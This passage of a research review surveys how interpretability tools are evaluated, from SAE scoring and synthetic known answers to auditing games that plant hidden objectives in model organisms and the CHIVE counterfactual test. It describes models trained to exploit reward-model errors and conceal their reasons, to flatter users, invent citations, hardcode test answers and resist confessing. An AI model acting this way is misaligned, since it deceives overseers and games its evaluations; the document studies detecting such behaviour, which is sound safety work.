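Even a stable interpretability score is of limited use if it predicts nothing else. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each for interpretability with SAEBench and for steering with AxBench. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of SAE pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways. Tau was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

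The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at about 50 active latents. It disappeared or turned slightly negative at 520 and above. Some of the link may come from the labels, which were also a problem in AxBench. If a label is wrong, a judge can't use it to predict where the latent fires, and steering with the latent won't produce the labeled concept.

Wang and colleagues then kept only latents that strongly changed how confident the model was about its next token. This raised steering scores by roughly a factor of two or more. They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappeared after this selection, with a tau of −0.07. But that figure relates interpretability to the percentage by which steering improved, and an SAE that starts low has more room to improve. If one SAE goes from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.20 to 0.40, the first gains 200%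 and the second 100%, but the second still steers better. So the result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from selection, but leaves open whether the more interpretable SAEs still steer better afterwards.

### Checking the scores against a known answer

Random controls set a floor for a score, and a perfect dictionary can set a ceiling. Chanin used both, on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. The perfect dictionary contained the 4,096 most common features, and each of its latents fired exactly when its feature did. The spoiled dictionaries used as controls included a trained SAE with its directions shuffled among its latents. Sparse probing gives this SAE the same score as the original, because it never uses the directions.

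The two tests that ablate latents, SCR and TPP, had the most serious failures. When SCR ablated many latents, its scores fell as true quality rose. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, both SCR and TPP scores declined during training when the tests ablated 500 latents, as if training made an SAE worse. Chanin advises against using either. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of SAEBench's original five.

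Small improvements were hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only seven of 34 measures could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from chance variation. Four of those seven were plain measures of reconstruction. These are precise, but the first synthetic dataset of Korznikov and colleagues showed that this doesn't make them valid.

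Synthetic activations don't come from language, and no model computes with them. To provide a known answer inside a working language model, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories and let only the eight strongest of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire on any token. Each MLP's output is then a sum of at most eight known vectors, one per active neuron, the kind of structure SAEs and transcoders try to find.

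The neurons also seem to have clear meanings, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Their interpretability score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dictionaries with nearly random directions had reached 0.88 on a similar test. But the comparison of SAEs with transcoders depends only on the neurons' vectors, which are known with certainty.

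Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, each with 8,192 latents, of which eight could fire at a time. For every neuron, they found the latent whose output direction was closest to its own. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. With 8,192 random directions, the average would still be about 0.24, because each neuron is matched to the closest one. The transcoder exceeded this baseline by about twice as much as the SAE did. Its error in reproducing the output was also about a quarter of the SAE's.

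### Whether the known answer favours transcoders

The sparse transformer's MLP and a transcoder have nearly the same formula:

MLP: output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Transcoder: output = W_out · TopK(W_in x + b)

A transcoder that copied the neurons' weights would reproduce the layer almost exactly, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the test unfair. The SAE's assumption also holds exactly, since every output is a sparse sum of 8,192 fixed vectors. The SAE is also given the output it has to reproduce, while the transcoder has to predict it from the layer's input. The transcoder still kept its lead when they allowed four or 16 latents to fire, or used BatchTopK or Matryoshka versions, so that its formula no longer matched the layer's.

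This defence doesn't account for how an SAE decides which latents should fire. Suppose eight neurons are active with strength 1 and all the neurons' vectors point in random directions in the model's 256 dimensions, so two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/16. If the SAE checks for a neuron by measuring how far the output points along that neuron's vector, the reading for an inactive neuron will typically be about √8/16 ≈ 0.18 above or below zero. Among more than 8,000 inactive neurons, the highest reading will be around 0.67. The reading for a neuron active with strength 0.5 would usually be lower than that, and the SAE would miss it. Training can find better weights, but a single weighted sum of the output can't remove all the interference.

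The transcoder avoids the problem because it receives the input, and each neuron computes its strength from that input with a single weighted sum. This advantage remains when the number of active latents changes. The known answer therefore favours the transcoder's objective, even though the SAE's dictionary could in principle hold every true vector.

The advantage extends beyond the test, however. Neurons in ordinary MLPs also compute their activations from the layer's input, so a researcher who wants to find the units of an MLP's computation has good reason to prefer a transcoder. The comparison is less informative about the residual stream, where most of the SAEs in AxBench and the probing studies were trained. An activation there is the sum of many layers' outputs, so no single set of neurons could serve as the known answer.

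## Finding a planted behaviour: auditing games as a shared test

A known answer can also be a behaviour. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, such as a bias towards one country's interests, and ask an investigator who doesn't know the trait to name it. They call this model a model organism. The investigator can chat with the model and gets one further tool, which may return a list of latents, a set of likely tokens or a paragraph of English. The investigator always ends with a guess in words, which a judge who knows the trait marks right or wrong. This means the investigator does the conversion step for every tool, and each tool is scored by its uplift, which is how much it improves the investigator's results over chat alone.

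### From four teams to repeatable games

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that became the template for later ones. To win, a team had to identify the hidden aim of a specially trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. Reward models are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during its training. The researchers taught Haiku that reward models really make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

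The three teams that had the training data and access to the model's internals all won. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, lost. The winners succeeded by finding the small part of the data that described the errors. One team did this with an SAE after 90 minutes of work by a single researcher. The team prompted the model with sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active latents.

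The researchers later typed the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. It found the incriminating documents just as well. The SAE did better when they started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Searching the data with the recipe returned only more recipes, but the latents active while the model wrote it included some about reward-model errors.

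People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the game to AI agents, which can start fresh as often as researchers like. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and a separate process combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning.

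According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as an index to those documents. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same game it used to score them, so the win rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other games.

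### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model with one planted behaviour can't show whether it works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 target models made from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to admit them. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The researchers planted each behaviour using either chat transcripts that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates evasive answers, or a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

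The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It works until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if a judge model decides that any guess matches the planted behaviour. With ten guesses, an agent could name flattery by luck without investigating, but the agent that only has chat also gets ten guesses.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, chat alone and chat with each of 12 tools. They ran each configuration 896 times, 16 times on every model. The standard error of a difference between two configurations is therefore at most about 2.4 percentage points on these models, though the results could differ more for other behaviours.

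Three of the tools change how the agent samples from the target. Prefilling forces a reply to begin with chosen words, user sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside any chat. Each has a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. The agent can also read the 50 most suspicious conversations between the target and Petri, a separate auditing program.

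| Added to chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Plain versions of the same three tools | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The other four tools that use internals are SAE latents, the logit lens, activation oracles, and steering with a vector taken from prompts that draw out confessions. The published averages imply a mean between 38% and 39% for these four, about 3 points above chat alone. Activation oracles and confession steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens added little.

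The results behind these averages varied widely between target models. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, the five tools that use internals averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript-trained models with SFT, they made almost no difference, and on both kinds of KTO-trained model they lowered success by nearly 4 points. Scaffolded text completion, the leading tool, reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two kinds of document-trained model, but its overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% on transcript-trained ones. This tool makes the model continue plain text, which is also the format of the invented documents.

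SAEs did help in some cases. On one of the models with a planted scepticism towards AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with chat and SAE latents. The latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about policy. But on the same model, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

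The figures above are Sheshadri and colleagues' corrected results. A fault in the KTO data had trained some models to continue past their own reply and invent the user's next message, which one model did in 66.3% of replies on a targeted test. Sheshadri and colleagues repaired the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The main ranking was the same in the version published in March, with scaffolded tools performing best and chat alone succeeding about 37% of the time.

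### Why good evidence did not help the agent

Running the full agent takes a lot of computation, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without it. In one test, Haiku 4.5 read a tool's entire output at once and made ten guesses. In another, a judge who knew the planted behaviour checked whether at least a tenth of the outputs pointed clearly towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. With SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, the agent also had more to sort through, because it received readings from 50 prompts, while the tests without it used readings from only one, "What is your goal?"

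In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When given this plain version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained models for which scaffolded text completion reliably revealed the behaviour. With prefilling, the agent often forced the target to begin its response with words the target would probably have written anyway.

Other tools gave the agent false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with one behaviour, deference to users who are wrong, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But for a strong concern with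 animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37.

In a third group of cases, the agent had relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, or none. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. Its active latents included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more and more cheerful during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent called it sycophancy. The agent has to choose among many possible explanations, so it can miss evidence that a judge who knows the behaviour would easily recognise.

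These failures affect the score differently. An agent that ignores a tool scores about the same as it would with chat alone, which fits the 34.5% to 35.0% for the plain sampling tools. A score well below chat alone, as with honesty steering, means that the agent used the tool in place of something that worked better. Researchers can't tell from the success rate alone whether an agent ignored a tool or misread it, so they also have to read the transcripts.

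### The tool or the investigator's skill

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give a formula that helps to separate a tool's information from the investigator's use of it. In their game, the investigator predicts a model's yes-or-no answers. Let D be the questions and answers it has seen, V any explanation the model gives, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of an ideal predictor, then

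0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond everything else the predictor has. The left-hand side can't be negative, because an ideal predictor could ignore the output. Honesty steering's loss of 13 points in AuditBench is therefore evidence about how Haiku 4.5 used a limited budget, and doesn't show whether the steered replies contained useful information. When the tool reveals nothing new, the right-hand side is zero and no investigator, however skilled, can gain from the tool.

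Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each case has ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. The investigator, GPT-5.1, sees ten cases with the model's answers, plus one tool's output on the same ten, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cases. The instructions are the same for every tool.

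| Added to the ten cases | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE latents with descriptions | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote among decision trees, no language model | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

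When the model explains itself truthfully, asking it works better than using RelP, the gradient-based attribution method that had shrunk neuron circuits. When its explanations are false, RelP helps by about 4 or 5 points, and the SAE and transcoder tools don't reliably help. The last row is a simple program that never sees the model's internals but assumes that the rule is a decision tree. With false explanations, it comes within 0.2 points of RelP, so knowing the form of the rule helped nearly as much as the best interpretability tool.

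They also measured each tool's signal without an investigator, by calculating how much of the variation in its scores for fields was explained by whether the field was in the rule. After controlling for the field and its value, the share was about 56% for RelP and 0.1% for SAE latents chosen by gradient, so even a more skilled investigator could have learned little from those SAE scores. However, they counted only latents whose automatic descriptions mention the field, so poor descriptions may have hidden some of the signal.

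RelP also gave the investigator more information than the gain in accuracy reflects. For models without a trained explanation, it raised the investigator's F1 score for naming the right fields by 16.8 points, but accuracy by only 4.7 points. An investigator can know that horsepower matters without knowing where the cut-off is.

The ranking in Pando stayed much the same with a budget of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 cases, although RelP's lead of about 10 points at three cases shrank as cases were added. It also held when the investigator changed. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Code, try 78 variants of the investigator over about 25 hours. The best one beat the RelP investigator by 1 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error, and the agent found no useful way to add SAE latents.

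AuditBench's ranking is less secure, because the tools had unequal budgets. One call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 replies from the target, while one chat message returns a single reply. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools accept no input and always return readings from the same 50 generic prompts, so the agent can't apply them to a suspicious conversation. Those prompts are unlikely to trigger a behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic. A matched test would have the second model write varied prompts for the SAE as well. Until someone runs that test, AuditBench is stronger evidence that scaffolding helps than that a model's words reveal more than its activations.

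The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens also excludes tool outputs, so a long output doesn't use up the limit, though it still takes up the agent's attention. *How to train your model organism* (2026) accounts for access by counting each request to a tool that reads internals as two of the auditor's turns.

Tuning may have affected the ranking too. Sheshadri and colleagues chose filters and steering strengths using 12 SFT-trained models out of the 56. This could be one reason the tools that use internals did worse on KTO-trained models.

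The main results use only one investigator, so they can't show how a stronger one would affect the ranking of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolds to matter less as agents improve. A strong agent could write 100 varied prompts by itself, which would help the plain tools catch up. It might also make better use of a list of latents. But it would also learn more from chat alone, so every tool would add less.

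### How the behaviour was trained in

AuditBench's results differed between training methods, but the strength of the behaviours may have differed too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) matched that strength across methods. They trained 61 small models, based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, favour Italian food, or mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often when prompted and rarely otherwise.

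Six of the methods add the behaviour to a finished model, as most earlier studies did. The seventh repeats one stage of OLMo's original training with part of the data changed. Szablewski and colleagues consider this more realistic, since a real fault would arise during training rather than being added afterwards. Another 96 models, which they call students, learned the behaviour from the outputs of a model that already had it.

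Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the trained models, 16.3% in the students and 10.8% in models from the repeated training stage. The other training methods had no stable ranking. A method that made cake facts easy to find could make Italian food hard to find, and the order sometimes changed with the base model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which people had expected to hide a behaviour better, lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and changed it little in four. Shuffling the order of the training data made hardly any difference, so the larger effects are probably not training noise.

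An interpretability tool's score in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the target model was made. *How to train your model organism* found something similar in models with planted clinical biases. Among the models with a gender bias, the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers, revealed less of the bias in those that had kept more of their general chat quality (correlation −0.40). *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests such tools on behaviour nobody planted, says it is unclear whether uplift from these games carries over to that setting.

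Szablewski and colleagues tested four tools and scored them in two ways. For activation oracles and steering, a language model that didn't know the behaviour read the output and proposed what the behaviour might be, and a judge marked the proposal. For the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a judge who knew the behaviour instead picked out the relevant words among the 100 most likely tokens, and the score was the total probability of those words.

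If "submarine" and "naval" together have a probability of 0.04 in such a list, the lens gets a positive score, even though a reader who didn't know what to look for might miss both words among the other 98. Scoring the lenses this way therefore skips the step where AuditBench's agent often failed, which was choosing the right hypothesis. The units also differ, since steering gets a relevance mark from 1 to 5 and the oracle gets a percentage. We can't tell from these results whether a lens works better than an oracle, but we can see how any one tool's score changes with the training method, which is what Szablewski and colleagues mainly wanted to know. To compare the tools, they could give the token lists to the same uninformed reader and have the same judge mark its proposals.

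All four tools could also use the difference between the target's activations and those of the model it came from, and the strongest results generally depended on this difference. An auditor of a new commercial model may not have an earlier version to compare it with. The same limitation applies to part of Shone and Dunlap's auditing with neurons.

### Natural language autoencoders in the 2025 game

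An NLA might spare the investigator some of this interpretation, because its output is already prose. The half that writes the description, the describer, receives a prompt with one placeholder token, and the activation h takes the place of that token's usual vector. The other half, the reconstructor, turns the description into an estimate ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

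1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. The reconstructor can learn from the error directly. The describer can't, because no gradient passes through a choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement. In the openly released versions, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that led to a better reconstruction. The initial training on summaries explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and the main training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

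The two halves could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain made-up details about the text. Claims about its general theme are more reliable, as are claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate with 50 further training steps that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

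Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the 2025 model that exploits reward-model errors. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could chat with the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE at the same layer on general text without the invented documents. A run counted as a win if the investigator's report established that the target had learned that the reward-model errors it exploits are a documented phenomenon.

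Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual errors, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea that connected them. The 13% from July 2025 is not a baseline for this result, because those agents used a different investigator model and different software.

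How much NLAs helped depended on which training data investigators could search. When they could search all of it, NLAs still raised the win rate, while SAEs didn't reliably do so. When they could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. Investigators did better with this smaller collection than with all the data. When they had all the data, they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there.

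The set-up gave the NLA an advantage. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the documents, while the SAE started without that knowledge. A real auditor with access to the target's weights could also start from a copy, but some of the NLA's success may come from knowledge in the describer's weights rather than from the activation it was given. This could be tested by giving the describer activations from an unaltered model and counting how often it still mentions reward-model errors.

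The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model errors, which gave both the NLAs and the SAE an advantage. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual errors but never reward models in general, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also changed the earlier game's grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. They finalised the new rules after grading 22 reports by hand and then applied them to every run, so NLAs and SAEs were graded by the same rules, but the change makes comparisons with older win rates even less reliable.

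There is separate evidence that NLAs can read a secret their own weights don't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took describers trained on ordinary models and applied them, unchanged, to versions of those models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three such versions of one model received the same text, the describer gave a different answer for each. Since the text and the describer were the same each time, the difference must have come from the activations.

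In the reward-model game, most investigators who had an NLA but no training data still lost. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed, such as the chocolate, to the aim behind it.

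## Predicting the effect of a changed prompt: a test on natural behaviour

Auditing games test tools on behaviour that researchers deliberately put into a model. Most of the odd behaviour that developers want explained arises on its own, so there is no known cause to check an explanation against. Researchers can still test whether the explanation predicts what the model does. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say "yes" about penguins too. If it says "no", the explanation has misled the reader. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) turned this idea into a measure called counterfactual simulatability, under which an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what the model does when the input changes.

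Chen and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanation and infer how the model would answer related questions. With explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, people correctly inferred the model's answer about 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. How convincing people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model's answers. The measure also passed a control test, in which the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

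A predictor may do well without any explanation, so the measure needs a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same predictor answers with and without the explanation, and the uplift is the difference in accuracy. Anything the predictor can read can replace the explanation, including a list of latents or a description of an activation, so the measure can compare tools with different outputs. The measure also fits the demand in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

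### How CHIVE finds behaviours and tests their causes

In August 2026, Adam Karvonen, Euan Ong, Subhash Kantamneni and Samuel Marks applied the measure to behaviour that nobody had planted. *Would this change your answer?* describes their four-step procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

1. Sample: the target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
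2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. Investigate: Opus 4.6 edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find out what causes the behaviour. After each edit, the target gives 30 new answers, and another model counts how many show the behaviour.
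4. Verify: Opus 4.6 judges how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and the team keeps only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

One investigation began when a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded number is from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually said the result was between 2 and 9. The investigator suspected that the parameter names caused the error, because they suggest the limits of a range.

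| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error | Change, in percentage points | Label for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) | | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 of 30 (3%) | −83 | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | −43 | None |
| Rename max and min to upper and lower | 57% | −30 | None |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% | −13 | False |
| Show the function without the other code | 93% | +7 | False |

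Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. Every claim is that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, in either direction. The team labels a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discards claims in between. The false claims are plausible because each one comes from a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing.

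The gap between 15 and 50 protects the labels from sampling noise. With 30 answers on each side, the standard error of a difference can be as large as 13 points. An edit with no effect would almost never show a 50-point change, but an edit with a true effect of 30 points would show a change of 15 or less about one time in nine. The team also repeated each experiment with a freshly written version of the edit and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that failed to reproduce. Two other filters removed claims with vague causes and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

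The investigator's written explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong, so they don't affect the scoring. The labels come only from the measured rates.

### Activation oracles and the problem of nearby text

The team tested three tools that read activations: SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles. To build an oracle that answers questions about activations, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the target model. The user writes a question with a placeholder token for each activation, and the oracle adds the activation v to its own internal state h at that token, early in the network:

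h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers can go through the same oracle. Training uses about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and prediction of the tokens just before or after the activations. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B takes about ten hours on one H100. On models trained to keep a word secret, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

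A correct answer from an oracle doesn't prove that it read the model's state. Because it was trained to recover nearby tokens, it may reconstruct the text and answer from that, a shortcut called text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on an earlier benchmark, a language model that saw only the input text matched or beat tools that describe activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full input would also do well on the five tests they used to track NLA training.

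The LessWrong post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test that keeps the text constant while the model's situation changes. Qwen3-32B worked on maths problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. The test used 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's reasoning on both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

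Text inversion can't explain every success of such tools. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* makes this point about the describer that gave different readings of the same text for three versions of a model. In CHIVE, the baseline predictor has no tool but already has the whole transcript, so a tool that only recovers the text can't produce uplift.

### No uplift from any of the three tools

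The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It received the transcript, the behaviour, its original rate and the proposed edit, then gave a probability that the claim was true. When given a tool, it could call it up to five times before answering. Each call to the oracle let the predictor ask one question about a chosen stretch of the transcript. A call to the NLA returned descriptions at up to 32 token positions, and a call to the SAE returned the 15 strongest latents, with their automatic descriptions, at up to 32 positions.

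The table shows the AUROC for Gemma's 1,294 claims.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. An Opus model had run the investigations, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Opus from the transcript alone, so there is no sign that the test favours the model family that built it. Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE. Like the loss from honesty steering in AuditBench, this reflects how the agent used the tools, which may still have contained useful information.

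Opus did not simply ignore the tools. With the NLA, it changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Gemma's set has 682 true claims and 612 false ones, so overall accuracy was

transcript only: (0.73 × 682 + 0.74 × 612) / 1,294 ≈ 73.5%

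with the NLA: (0.63 × 682 + 0.81 × 612) / 1,294 ≈ 71.5%

The published rates of changed answers imply a loss of about two points with the SAE as well, and about one point with the oracle. AUROC fell by less because it depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims. If a tool makes the predictor more doubtful about every claim, some answers change from yes to no, but the ranking stays the same.

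The team tried several ways to get better results from the tools, but none produced uplift. They allowed two, five or ten calls per claim and 16, 32 or 64 token positions per call. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. On transcripts shorter than 800 tokens, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token at once, so no positions had to be chosen. They also rewrote the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

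The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned in writing before answering. With written reasoning, the transcript-only baseline's AUROC rose to 0.87, which left less room for improvement. But when the team kept only the claims on which the baseline was unsure, its AUROC fell to 0.78 and the tools still added nothing. The filters don't explain the result either, since the tools gave no uplift on Gemma's full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims.

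### Descriptions of both parts but not of the link

A true claim in CHIVE identifies a feature of the prompt that drives a behaviour. The tools' outputs nearly always contained descriptions of both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For the 479 true claims in a subset of Gemma's claims, a judge model read every NLA description that the predictor had requested. It found an explicit causal statement for three of them (0.6%). This share rose only to 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions of every token in the transcripts, so the predictor's choice of tokens was not the main problem.

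Weaker clues were common. A judge without access to the labels found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The number of clues alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding the clues to that predictor's estimate raised the AUROC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

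The NLA's descriptions improved some predictions and worsened others. In one case, a user pasted in code that a decompiler had reconstructed from a finished program, and Gemma wrongly explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would make the same mistake if given the expression alone. The descriptions mentioned preventing optimisation at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.72, which was the correct direction.

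In another case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers. This was plausible, since xqc is one, but it led the predictor to conclude that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in that default setting.

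A reader of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, asked whether the tools more often suggested wrong causes or missed the right one. The changed answers fit a missed cause, since the predictor may take a description's failure to mention the feature as a cause as evidence that the feature doesn't matter. But the xqc case shows that a wrong cause can push the predictor in the same direction, so these figures can't show which error was more common.

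### What the design leaves out

The predictors could read activations but not change them or run the target on a new prompt. Otherwise, a predictor could get the label by making the proposed edit and counting the answers. Steering, or patching in activations from another run, could come close to the same experiment. The rule therefore excludes the methods that provide direct causal evidence, even though the test is about causes.

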